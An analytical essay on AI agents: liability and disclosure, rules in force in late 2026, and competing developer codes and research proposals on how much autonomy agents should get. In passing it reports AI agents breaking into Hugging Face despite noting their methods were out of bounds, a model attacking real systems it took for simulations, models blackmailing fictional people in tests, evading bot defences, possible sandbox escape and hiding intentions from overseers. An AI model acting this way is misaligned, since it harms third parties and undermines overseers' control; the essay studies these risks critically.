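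Better design can answer much of the objection. An agent could show a different identifier to each website, so that the railway and a pharmacy could not match their records of the same user. The operator would keep a record of which user the identifiers belonged to and disclose it only in a formal dispute. Operators could also delete records after a fixed period. But the period has to be long enough for victims to discover the harm, and OpenAI took almost two months to discover that its agent had entered an Australian health portal.

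### What developers disclose

Outsiders also need to know how developers have tested an agent, to decide whether to admit it and, afterwards, to judge whether the developer was careless. The best survey of this is *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026. They examined 30 prominent agents, using public documents and correspondence with developers.

Of the 30 agents, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no published information about outside testing. Staufer and colleagues classed 13 agents at the highest levels of autonomy, and found safety evaluations of the agent itself for only 4 of them. An evaluation of the underlying model does not cover the operator's tools and approval steps. The Index also found at least six agents that imitated human browsing in ways that help them get past websites' bot defences, so Amazon's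 complaint applies to more companies than Perplexity and Meta.

A company that publishes nothing may still have tested its agent thoroughly, so these figures measure disclosure, not safety. They also describe the situation at the end of 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since published detailed results on hijacking for newer models. The Index found that most agents run on models from a few large developers, so a railway dealing with a small operator's assistant may find plenty of information about the underlying model but almost none about the assistant itself.

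### The rules at the end of 2026

Few binding rules are specifically about agents. Most of the law that applies to them covers AI, software or business in general.

| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California's Assembly Bill 316 | Binding | Stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models and disclosure to people | Binding | Requires safety work on the most capable models, and systems that tell people they are dealing with AI |
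| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Adopted, but postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Will require risk management, records and human oversight |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Adopted, for products sold from 9 December 2026 | Makes producers liable for some harm from defective software |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary | Advises organisations on limits, responsibility and controls |
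| US standards agency's work on agents | Voluntary | Develops standards for security and identity |
| SAFE AI Act in the US Congress | Proposed | Would make developers liable for some harm to third parties |

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents, so its duties depend on the model and on what the agent does. An agent that ranks job applicants would count as high-risk, while one that buys train tickets normally would not. The EU postponed the high-risk duties in July, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates. Until then, a company using the hiring agent doesn't have to meet the Act's requirements for records and human oversight, though laws on discrimination and data protection still apply. The duty to disclose AI is already in force, but it protects people who deal with an AI system and does not clearly require an agent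 to identify itself to a website's server.

The Product Liability Directive will help some victims more directly, because they won't have to prove that the producer was careless. It covers injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. It wouldn't cover the £58 ticket, the missed interview or the loss of a company's database.

The framework that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026 advises organisations to limit an agent's access before they start using it, divide responsibility clearly among the people and companies involved, and choose when a person must approve an action. This is sensible advice for the railway example, because the operator and developer could agree in advance who pays for which mistakes. But their agreement would not bind the passenger, and a company breaks no law by ignoring the framework.

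The US National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. It also asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents, give them access and record what they do. Its standards are voluntary, but a judge may treat a widely used standard as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes it as a discussion draft that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A good argument for this is that liability would give developers a financial reason to reduce a model's tendency to break into systems or invent false identities, which they can change and third parties can't.

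The main argument against it is that the developer controls only part of the agent. An operator that gives an agent a powerful credential and removes every approval step may deserve most of the blame for what follows, and it will be less careful if the developer always pays. Congress could let developers recover money from careless operators after paying the victim. The draft would also need a workable definition of "unintended", since a vague request leaves many actions that nobody clearly intended or ruled out. Because the draft concerns third parties, it might help the passenger who missed the interview but would do little for the user with the wrong ticket.

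## How much freedom to act should AI models be given?

Liability law mostly determines who pays after an agent has done harm. Developers decide beforehand how much their models may do without approval, and several now publish the rules they want those models to follow. Microsoft's rules come from the division led by Suleyman, who three years earlier had forecast AI with the freedom to take actions.

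### Suleyman's position since 2023

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) described the advanced AI that Microsoft would try to build. Superintelligence usually means AI that far outperforms people at everything. Suleyman instead wanted systems that each concentrate on a field such as medicine or energy, and rejected "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". He argued that people would have to keep a self-improving system under control permanently, with every laboratory, start-up and government taking part, and that nobody he had met could say how to guarantee this. He expected narrower systems to be easier to control.

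Suleyman's main example was MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that solved 85% of the diagnostic puzzles from a medical journal, compared with about 20% for doctors. The doctors had to work without colleagues or reference books, so the gap is probably smaller in a real hospital. But the example supports part of his case, because a system that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor can be very useful with almost no autonomy. According to *Microsoft's superintelligence plan puts people first*, he told the news site Semafor that humanist superintelligence could not have total autonomy, improve itself or set its own goals.

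On 14 September 2026, Microsoft AI turned these ideas into a 37-page draft, the Humanist AI Code of Conduct, for its own MAI models. The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* reports that Suleyman described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts. The code takes priority over the policies of operators (the businesses that build products on the models), which take priority over users' preferences. Operators and users can adjust much of a model's behaviour, but they can't override the code's Human Control Requirements or its Absolute Constraints, which cover things like help with weapons of mass destruction.

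The first six rows of the table are the control requirements listed in Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models*, and the last row is a related rule. The right-hand column shows how each applies to the coding agent that works overnight on a website's payments library.

| Rule | What the coding agent should do |
|---|---|
| Accept interruption, correction and shutdown | If the programmer tells it to stop at 2 a.m., it stops, even if only one test is left to fix. |
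| Stay within the authorised scope | It upgrades the payments library and leaves the login page alone, however badly written that page is. |
| Set no goals of its own | If it notices a security hole elsewhere, it reports the hole and doesn't start a second project. |
| Gain no extra access | If it finds a forgotten password to the live database, it doesn't use it. |
| Hide nothing from human auditors | It leaves its failed and embarrassing commands in the log. |
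| Stop when authorisation ends | If it has permission to work until 6 a.m., it stops then and doesn't restart itself. |
| Fail the task sooner than break a rule | If the upgrade needs a change to a file it may not touch, it reports that it could not do the upgrade. |

The rule about goals is hard to apply because an agent has to make subgoals to plan, so the rule can't forbid every goal that a person didn't state. Repairing a file that the upgrade broke is clearly part of the job. The programmer might also welcome a rewrite of a slow function next to it, but didn't ask for one, so the agent has to guess whether that is in scope.

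The rule about authorisation depends on someone choosing a sensible stopping point. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) explains that autonomous work must have an agreed stopping condition, after which the model needs renewed permission. A fixed time is easy to check, but at 6 a.m. the agent may have changed only half the files that have to change together. An instruction to stop at the first point after 6 a.m. when all the tests pass would leave the website in a better state, but the agent might never reach that point, so the instruction would also need a final deadline.

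Hennis also describes a requirement that models tell people before carrying out operations with lasting effects. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) adds that a model's reasoning and its messages to other agents must remain understandable to people. Microsoft will have to train for this carefully, because developers who penalise a model for revealing bad intentions can teach it to hide them.

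### Scoring a broken rule as a failure

The last rule in the table addresses the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, where agents wrote that their methods were out of bounds but continued because the task was otherwise impossible. Under the code, staying within the limits is part of doing the task successfully, and Tom's Guide's *People matter more than AI* explains that a model can't justify a violation by saying that it helped finish the job.

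Training a model to behave this way takes more than giving violations a score of zero. Suppose a cheat that nobody detects scores 1, a detected cheat scores 0, and the developer detects cheats with probability *q*. A cheat then scores 1 − *q* on average. If an honest report of failure also scores 0, cheating still pays whenever detection is imperfect. The honest report needs a score *h* such that

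*h* > 1 − *q*.

Suppose a model scores 1 for solving a task or cheating undetected, 0 for a detected cheat, and *h* for honestly reporting failure. With 90% detection, cheating scores 0.1 on average, so *h* has to be more than 0.1 to make honest failure the better choice. But rewarding honest failure weakens the incentive to try. If *h* is 0.1 and a model has a 5% chance of solving a hard task honestly, trying and honestly reporting any failure scores 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145 on average, while giving up at once already scores 0.1. Better detection eases the problem because the developer can set *h* lower and still score honesty above cheating. The developer could also give detected cheats a negative score, but this will discourage good work if unusual solutions are sometimes mistaken for cheats.

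Hennis reports that the rule applies when success would "meaningfully" violate the code. The word prevents a model from abandoning a week's work over a trivial breach, but it also leaves the model to decide which breaches are trivial.

### Whether the code contradicts the 2023 forecast

In 2023 Suleyman said that the user would supply the goal, that people should set boundaries the technology could not cross, and that his company wasn't working on systems that form their own goals. The code mostly completes that forecast by spelling out the boundaries. An MAI agent could still refund a parcel, email the courier and work all night without anyone approving its steps, provided that someone had authorised the job and said when it should end.

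His word "autonomy" therefore makes the position sound stricter than it is. The code permits a lot of autonomy in the sense of acting without step-by-step approval. Its strictest limits are on permission (what the agent may do) and initiative (whether it starts things itself).

Suleyman's February 2026 forecast that AI would soon fully automate most office tasks is harder to reconcile with limits on AI's freedom to act. That same month, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) listed "advanced autonomy", the ability to complete expert-level tasks autonomously, among the risks the company assesses in its most advanced models. Both statements can be right, since a valuable ability can also be dangerous. But customers who buy full automation will often ask for fewer interruptions and broader permissions.

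Suleyman has continued to emphasise control. He called the Hugging Face attack "a warning shot", and in November told Reuters that his top priority was preventing harmful actions and getting models to behave as intended, according to The Korea Times' *Microsoft unveils AI models for coding, cybersecurity* (2026).

The code is still a draft. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that Microsoft was asking for feedback on it, and the six-week consultation ended in late October. Microsoft promised a revised version for the end of the year, to guide its models from 2027. As of 5 December 2026, it does not appear to have published one.

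### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI first published its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, in May 2024 and added rules for agents in September 2025. Under these rules, a model should act within a scope of autonomy that it and the user have agreed on. The scope covers the subgoals the model may pursue, the side effects it may cause, and when it must pause to ask. Each scope needs a time limit or similar condition, after which the model must stop unless someone renews its authority. The model should not adopt extra goals as ends in themselves, such as keeping itself running or gathering resources.

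Anthropic relies more on judgement. In January 2026 it published a long constitution for Claude, which explains its reasons and has few absolute prohibitions. Anthropic wants Claude to put a very high priority on not undermining legitimate human oversight. Claude may object to an instruction and decline to take part, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or resist shutdown. On long tasks, the constitution encourages Claude to avoid costly delays by making its choices clear and reversible and by continuing with other work after it asks a question. Claude should be especially careful just before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

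| | Microsoft's draft code | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose instructions count for most | The code, then operators, then users | OpenAI's own rules, then developers, then users | Anthropic, then operators, then users, with some exceptions |
| Instructions in files and web pages | No authority by default | No authority by default | Information to consider, not orders |
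| What limits a long task | Authorised scope and a stopping condition | Agreed scope and a stopping condition | Mainly Claude's judgement of what people have approved or would approve |
| If the task is blocked | Fail sooner than break the code | Stay within the scope, or ask to change it | Report the problem and don't get round a safeguard |

Fixed rules are easier to test, since an auditor can check whether an agent continued after its deadline. Judgement copes better with unforeseen cases, such as the courier's form that only the recipient may fill in, but a model with more room for judgement can also more easily rationalise an action it should not take. The documents still overlap a good deal, since Microsoft's rules leave a model to decide what is in scope and Anthropic's constitution is quite firm about shutdown.

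The companies also disagree about whether AI models could have moral status. Microsoft's code states that its AI is not conscious and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights, while Anthropic's constitution says the company is "deeply uncertain" whether Claude has moral status. If Claude did have interests, asking it to accept shutdown in every case could wrong it. Anthropic asks for this anyway, because nobody can yet verify that a model's values are good enough for people to give up the ability to shut it down.

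### A file transfer that stops halfway

InfoCom mentions a test in Microsoft's appendix in which a model has to stop a file transfer. The model should stop, but it should not undo the steps it has already completed unless told to.

Say that a company has asked its agent to transfer 1,000 customer files from an old server to a new one. After 500 files, an employee writes "Stop". Half of the customers now have files on the new server, and staff may not know which copy to update. Deleting the 500 transferred files might tidy this up, but whether it would help depends on facts the agent may not have:

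- The employee may have noticed that strangers can read the new server. Deleting the files there would then help, and every minute counts.
- The transfer tool may erase each original once its copy arrives. Deleting the transferred files would then destroy the only copies of 500 customers' records.
- The employee may only want to pause while a colleague uses the network. Deleting the files would then waste the first half of the work.

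Under Microsoft's code, the agent stops, lists the 500 files it has transferred, and asks what to do. The employee's message ended the agent's authority to make changes, including deletions meant to undo its own work.

OpenAI's Model Spec seems to lead to the same result because it limits the agent to the agreed scope. If the employee had said at the start, "If I cancel, put everything back," restoring the old state would be part of the task. Without such an agreement, restoring it would be an action nobody had approved. The Spec also tells models to keep side effects small and disclose them, so the agent should report the half-finished state without being asked.

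Claude should probably stop and ask too, because deletion is destructive and the constitution says to pause before destructive actions. The constitution also says that unfinished work can cause harm, so it is better for Claude to raise its own objections before starting, much as a surgeon with doubts should decline an operation rather than walk out halfway through. That advice is about Claude's own doubts and doesn't entitle it to continue after someone tells it to stop.

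The documents might give different guidance if the agent knew that strangers were downloading the files and the employee had stopped answering. Read strictly, Microsoft's code would require the agent to warn everyone it is authorised to contact and otherwise wait. Claude might have slightly more room to take a small, reversible step, such as making the folder private, if the company would clearly want this. Some customers would be better off if it did, but the same latitude would let a mistaken agent lock the company out of a server that was working normally.

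Better software can avoid much of this difficulty. A transfer tool can keep the originals until the whole job is done, save each incoming file under a temporary name, and offer a tested "undo" command. The employee can then continue or go back with one click. The stop button should also cut off the agent's access through the harness, so that it works whatever the model does.

### Criticisms of these codes

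Microsoft says it has not used the draft to train any current model, so there is no evidence yet that the code changes what a model does. Microsoft can reasonably reply that it published early so that people could object before training, which Suleyman has said will follow. It is also building tests for 15 behaviours, but InfoCom reports that Microsoft generated the example conversations in the appendix with its own model, MAI-Thinking-1. A model may give the right answer about a file transfer in a short conversation but behave differently thirty hours into a real task, when its record contains passwords and a failing test.

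A model may break a written rule even after being trained to follow it. OpenAI published its rules on scope ten months before its agents attacked Hugging Face, though it may not have trained its internal research model to follow them as closely as a public one. In its constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to be especially careful about concluding that a situation is unreal or that a safeguard doesn't apply. Yet Mythos 5 attacked real systems that it took for simulations, ignoring strong evidence that they were real.

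Training can still help. Anthropic points to substantial progress since its 2025 tests, in which models blackmailed fictional people. Its Alignment Science blog describes how researchers look for new problems by inventing settings where an agent's failure would do harm, simulating them with an open-source tool called Petri, and reading the transcripts themselves. They still find concerning behaviour. A published code makes this work more useful because researchers can compare the transcripts with it. Hennis similarly advises businesses to treat Microsoft's code as evidence of the company's intentions, not as a control.

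Competition may be a bigger problem than either of these. A company that accepts narrower or less autonomous models, as Microsoft says it is prepared to do, may lose customers to one that doesn't. Suleyman acknowledged in 2025 that less safe systems might develop faster and operate more freely, and called this a collective action problem. Still, businesses may pay more for an agent that stops when told to, especially if they would be liable for the damage. But much of the harm from a badly controlled agent falls on strangers, whose safety customers have less reason to pay for.

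Microsoft faces this competition inside its own products. Hennis notes that the code covers MAI models, including those that other businesses deploy, but not other companies' models that Microsoft uses or hosts. A customer who dislikes the code's limits could therefore choose a different model without leaving Microsoft. The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing* reports that the company has also begun to license its models' weights, the numbers that determine their behaviour, to customers who want to adapt them. Customers who train a model further can weaken the habits its developer trained into it, sometimes by accident. A contract can require customers to preserve those habits, but Microsoft will find it hard to check that they do.

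The same article reports that Microsoft is working on a general-purpose frontier model alongside its specialised ones. A general model gives up some of the safety Suleyman expected from narrowness, though it doesn't break a promise, since he wrote only that humanist systems "tend towards the domain specific". A user of the forum LessWrong who shared his 2025 statement in *towards humanist superintelligence* thought Suleyman was sincere, but expected some people to accuse him of safety washing, or using the language of safety for publicity. His sincerity matters less than whether Microsoft would delay a profitable model that failed its tests, a choice the company hasn't yet had to make in public.

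Some people want binding limits so that no company has to hold back alone. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls for off-switches on powerful systems and rejects designs that can resist shutdown, which is close to Microsoft's position. It would also prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Suleyman's team is trying to build a limited form of superintelligence now.

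### The case against fully autonomous agents

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face went further than Microsoft in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into their company. They grade agents by how much the model controls what the software does next. At the bottom, the model's output doesn't affect this at all. Higher up, it selects tools and then whole sequences of steps. At the top, it can write and run new code beyond limits that people have set in advance. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

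1. Each increase in autonomy means that people hand over some control to the system.
2. The models inside agents make errors that people can't reliably predict, and attackers can redirect them.
3. With less human control, these errors can do more harm before anyone corrects them, including harm to people's lives. The risk therefore grows with autonomy.
4. Agents that leave people some control can provide most of the benefits.
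5. The last step to full autonomy therefore adds more risk than benefit, and developers should not take it.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the value of human checks with a false alarm in 1980, when US warning computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Staff found the mistake by comparing the report with other warning systems, whereas a fully automatic response could have started a nuclear war.

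Giving a system more autonomy can make it safer, because people get tired and distracted. A 2025 study by Waymo's researchers, covering 56.7 million miles, found that its driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. But Waymo achieved this on one task, in cities it had prepared for, after years of supervised driving. An agent that can write any program has no such restricted task to practise, and Mitchell and colleagues, who claim that risk grows with autonomy, can fairly say they had that kind of system in mind.

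Whether an agent is fully autonomous also depends on how one reads "beyond limits". The overnight coding agent constantly writes and runs new code, but inside a sandbox. If the sandbox counts as a limit, the agent isn't fully autonomous, and the paper condemns something few developers say they want. If an agent counts as fully autonomous when it *could* escape its sandbox, some of the agents OpenAI tested this year had already reached the top level. The second reading makes the paper more relevant and suggests that developers should judge an agent's level by testing its containment rather than by reading their instructions to it.

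The weakest premise is that partly autonomous agents provide most of the benefits. That was plausible in early 2025, when agents often failed if left alone for an hour. As agents become able to complete longer tasks, each request for approval delays more useful work, so people give up more of the benefit.

### AI that answers but does not act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and 12 colleagues propose a different solution in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They note that companies are trying to build general agents that surpass people, and that training may give such agents goals nobody intended. An agent can usually achieve more of any goal if it stays switched on and gains resources, so a very capable agent may resist correction, and people may be unable to overcome its resistance. Bengio and his colleagues consider intelligence dangerous when it is combined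 with the means to affect the world and goals to pursue in it, so they propose keeping the intelligence and removing as much as possible of the other two.

They call the result a Scientist AI. One part forms theories that could explain the available data, and another answers questions by taking all of those theories into account. To estimate whether an action *A* will do harm, it averages over the theories *T*:

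*P*(harm | *A*, data) = Σ *P*(harm | *A*, *T*) × *P*(*T* | data),

where the sum runs over all the theories.

In the file-transfer case, the system might give a probability of 0.9 to the theory that the originals are still on the old server and 0.1 to the theory that the tool erased them. Deleting the transferred files does no harm if the first theory is true and certain harm if the second is, so the estimated probability of harm is 10%. An agent that acted only on the most likely theory would delete the transferred files.

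A Scientist AI could advise researchers or act as a guardrail that blocks another agent's action when the estimated risk is above a threshold. The threshold has to be very low for an agent that takes many actions. If the coding agent takes 2,400 actions in a night and each carries an independent 1 in 1,000 risk of harm, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − 0.999²⁴⁰⁰, or about 91%. To keep the risk for the whole night below 1%, the average risk per action would have to be about 1 in 240,000. Such small probabilities are very hard to estimate accurately, particularly for situations unlike any in the data.

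Critics can also object that a system that only answers questions is easily turned into one that acts. A program that repeatedly asked a Scientist AI for the next step towards a goal, and carried out each answer, would be a very capable agent. The proposal therefore protects people from goals that arise by accident in training, but not from a person or company that wants to build an agent. It also needs rules about who may connect the system to other tools, and to which ones.

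A system that only answers questions can't issue the refund for the late parcel. Bengio and colleagues would accept some loss of this kind, and the guardrail version would let ordinary agents do the work under supervision. Suleyman wants to let a system act but limit how many fields it covers, while a Scientist AI could know about every field but wouldn't act in any of them. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea, though companies have much less commercial reason to fund it than to fund agents.

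### The case for wider autonomy

Waiting for human approval can also do harm. If a website's payment service fails at 3 a.m., an agent with permission to restart it can have customers paying again within a minute, while one that needs approval may leave the service down until somebody wakes up. Teams of agents have solved open problems in mathematics after many failed attempts, and requiring a mathematician to approve each attempt would have slowed them to human speed. An assistant that handles routine forms without asking at every step may give a disabled person more control over their own day.

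Approval has a cost that can be compared with its benefit. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *d* the chance that a person notices the mistake when asked, and *c* the cost of the person's time and the delay. Asking is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

If a programmer's time costs £30 an hour, spending 20 seconds approving an AI model's edit to a disposable copy of a website costs about 17p. If 2% of edits are wrong, each mistake costs £5 to repair, and the programmer notices half of them, asking for approval saves only 5p per edit on average. Approving the deletion of a live database table might take two minutes and cost £1. If one such deletion in 1,000 is wrong and would cost £50,000, and the programmer again notices half of the mistakes, asking saves £25 on average.

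The formula also shows how too many requests make the important ones less useful. If a programmer who sees hundreds of requests a day notices only 5% of mistakes, asking about the deletion saves £2.50 instead of £25. Removing the pointless requests can therefore make an agent both more autonomous and safer. As models make fewer mistakes, *p* falls, and fewer actions are worth interrupting someone for.

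But people often don't have the numbers the formula requires. Tests can give a fair estimate of how often an agent makes a bad edit, but they can't show that it takes a disastrous action less than once in a million tasks. If the loss could be enormous, the answer depends almost entirely on that unknown rate. The programmer also counts only their own losses, while in the file-transfer case most of the harm from a leak would fall on the customers, who have no say in whether the agent asks first.

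Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that ordinary safeguards can deal with most of the risks of letting AI systems act. An AI system's power depends on the access people give it, and organisations already use audits, monitoring, least privilege and automatic cut-outs to limit the harm that fallible employees and machines can do. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a system prone to dangerous misunderstandings would make such mistakes in minor work long before anyone trusted it with something important, and that companies have commercial reasons not to deploy agents they can't control. On this view, there's no need to ban highly autonomous agents or to solve alignment completely before using them.

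This year's incidents give the argument some support, since the safeguards failed mainly where nobody had switched them on.

The argument depends on people using the safeguards. OpenAI had more expertise and more reason to be careful than almost any of its customers, and it still ran persistent agents without its monitors after several members of staff had seen warning signs. Safeguards that would be enough if everyone used them may not be enough in a small business that wants a job finished by morning. They also have to improve as quickly as the agents do, because an agent that is better at finding weaknesses in other people's software will be better at finding them in its own sandbox.

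Expanding an agent's freedom gradually would partly answer this objection, as long as the newly allowed actions are of the same kind as those in its record. After 10,000 refunds with few mistakes, the shop would have good reason to raise the agent's limit from £50 to £60. But it would have learned very little about whether to let the agent delete customer accounts.
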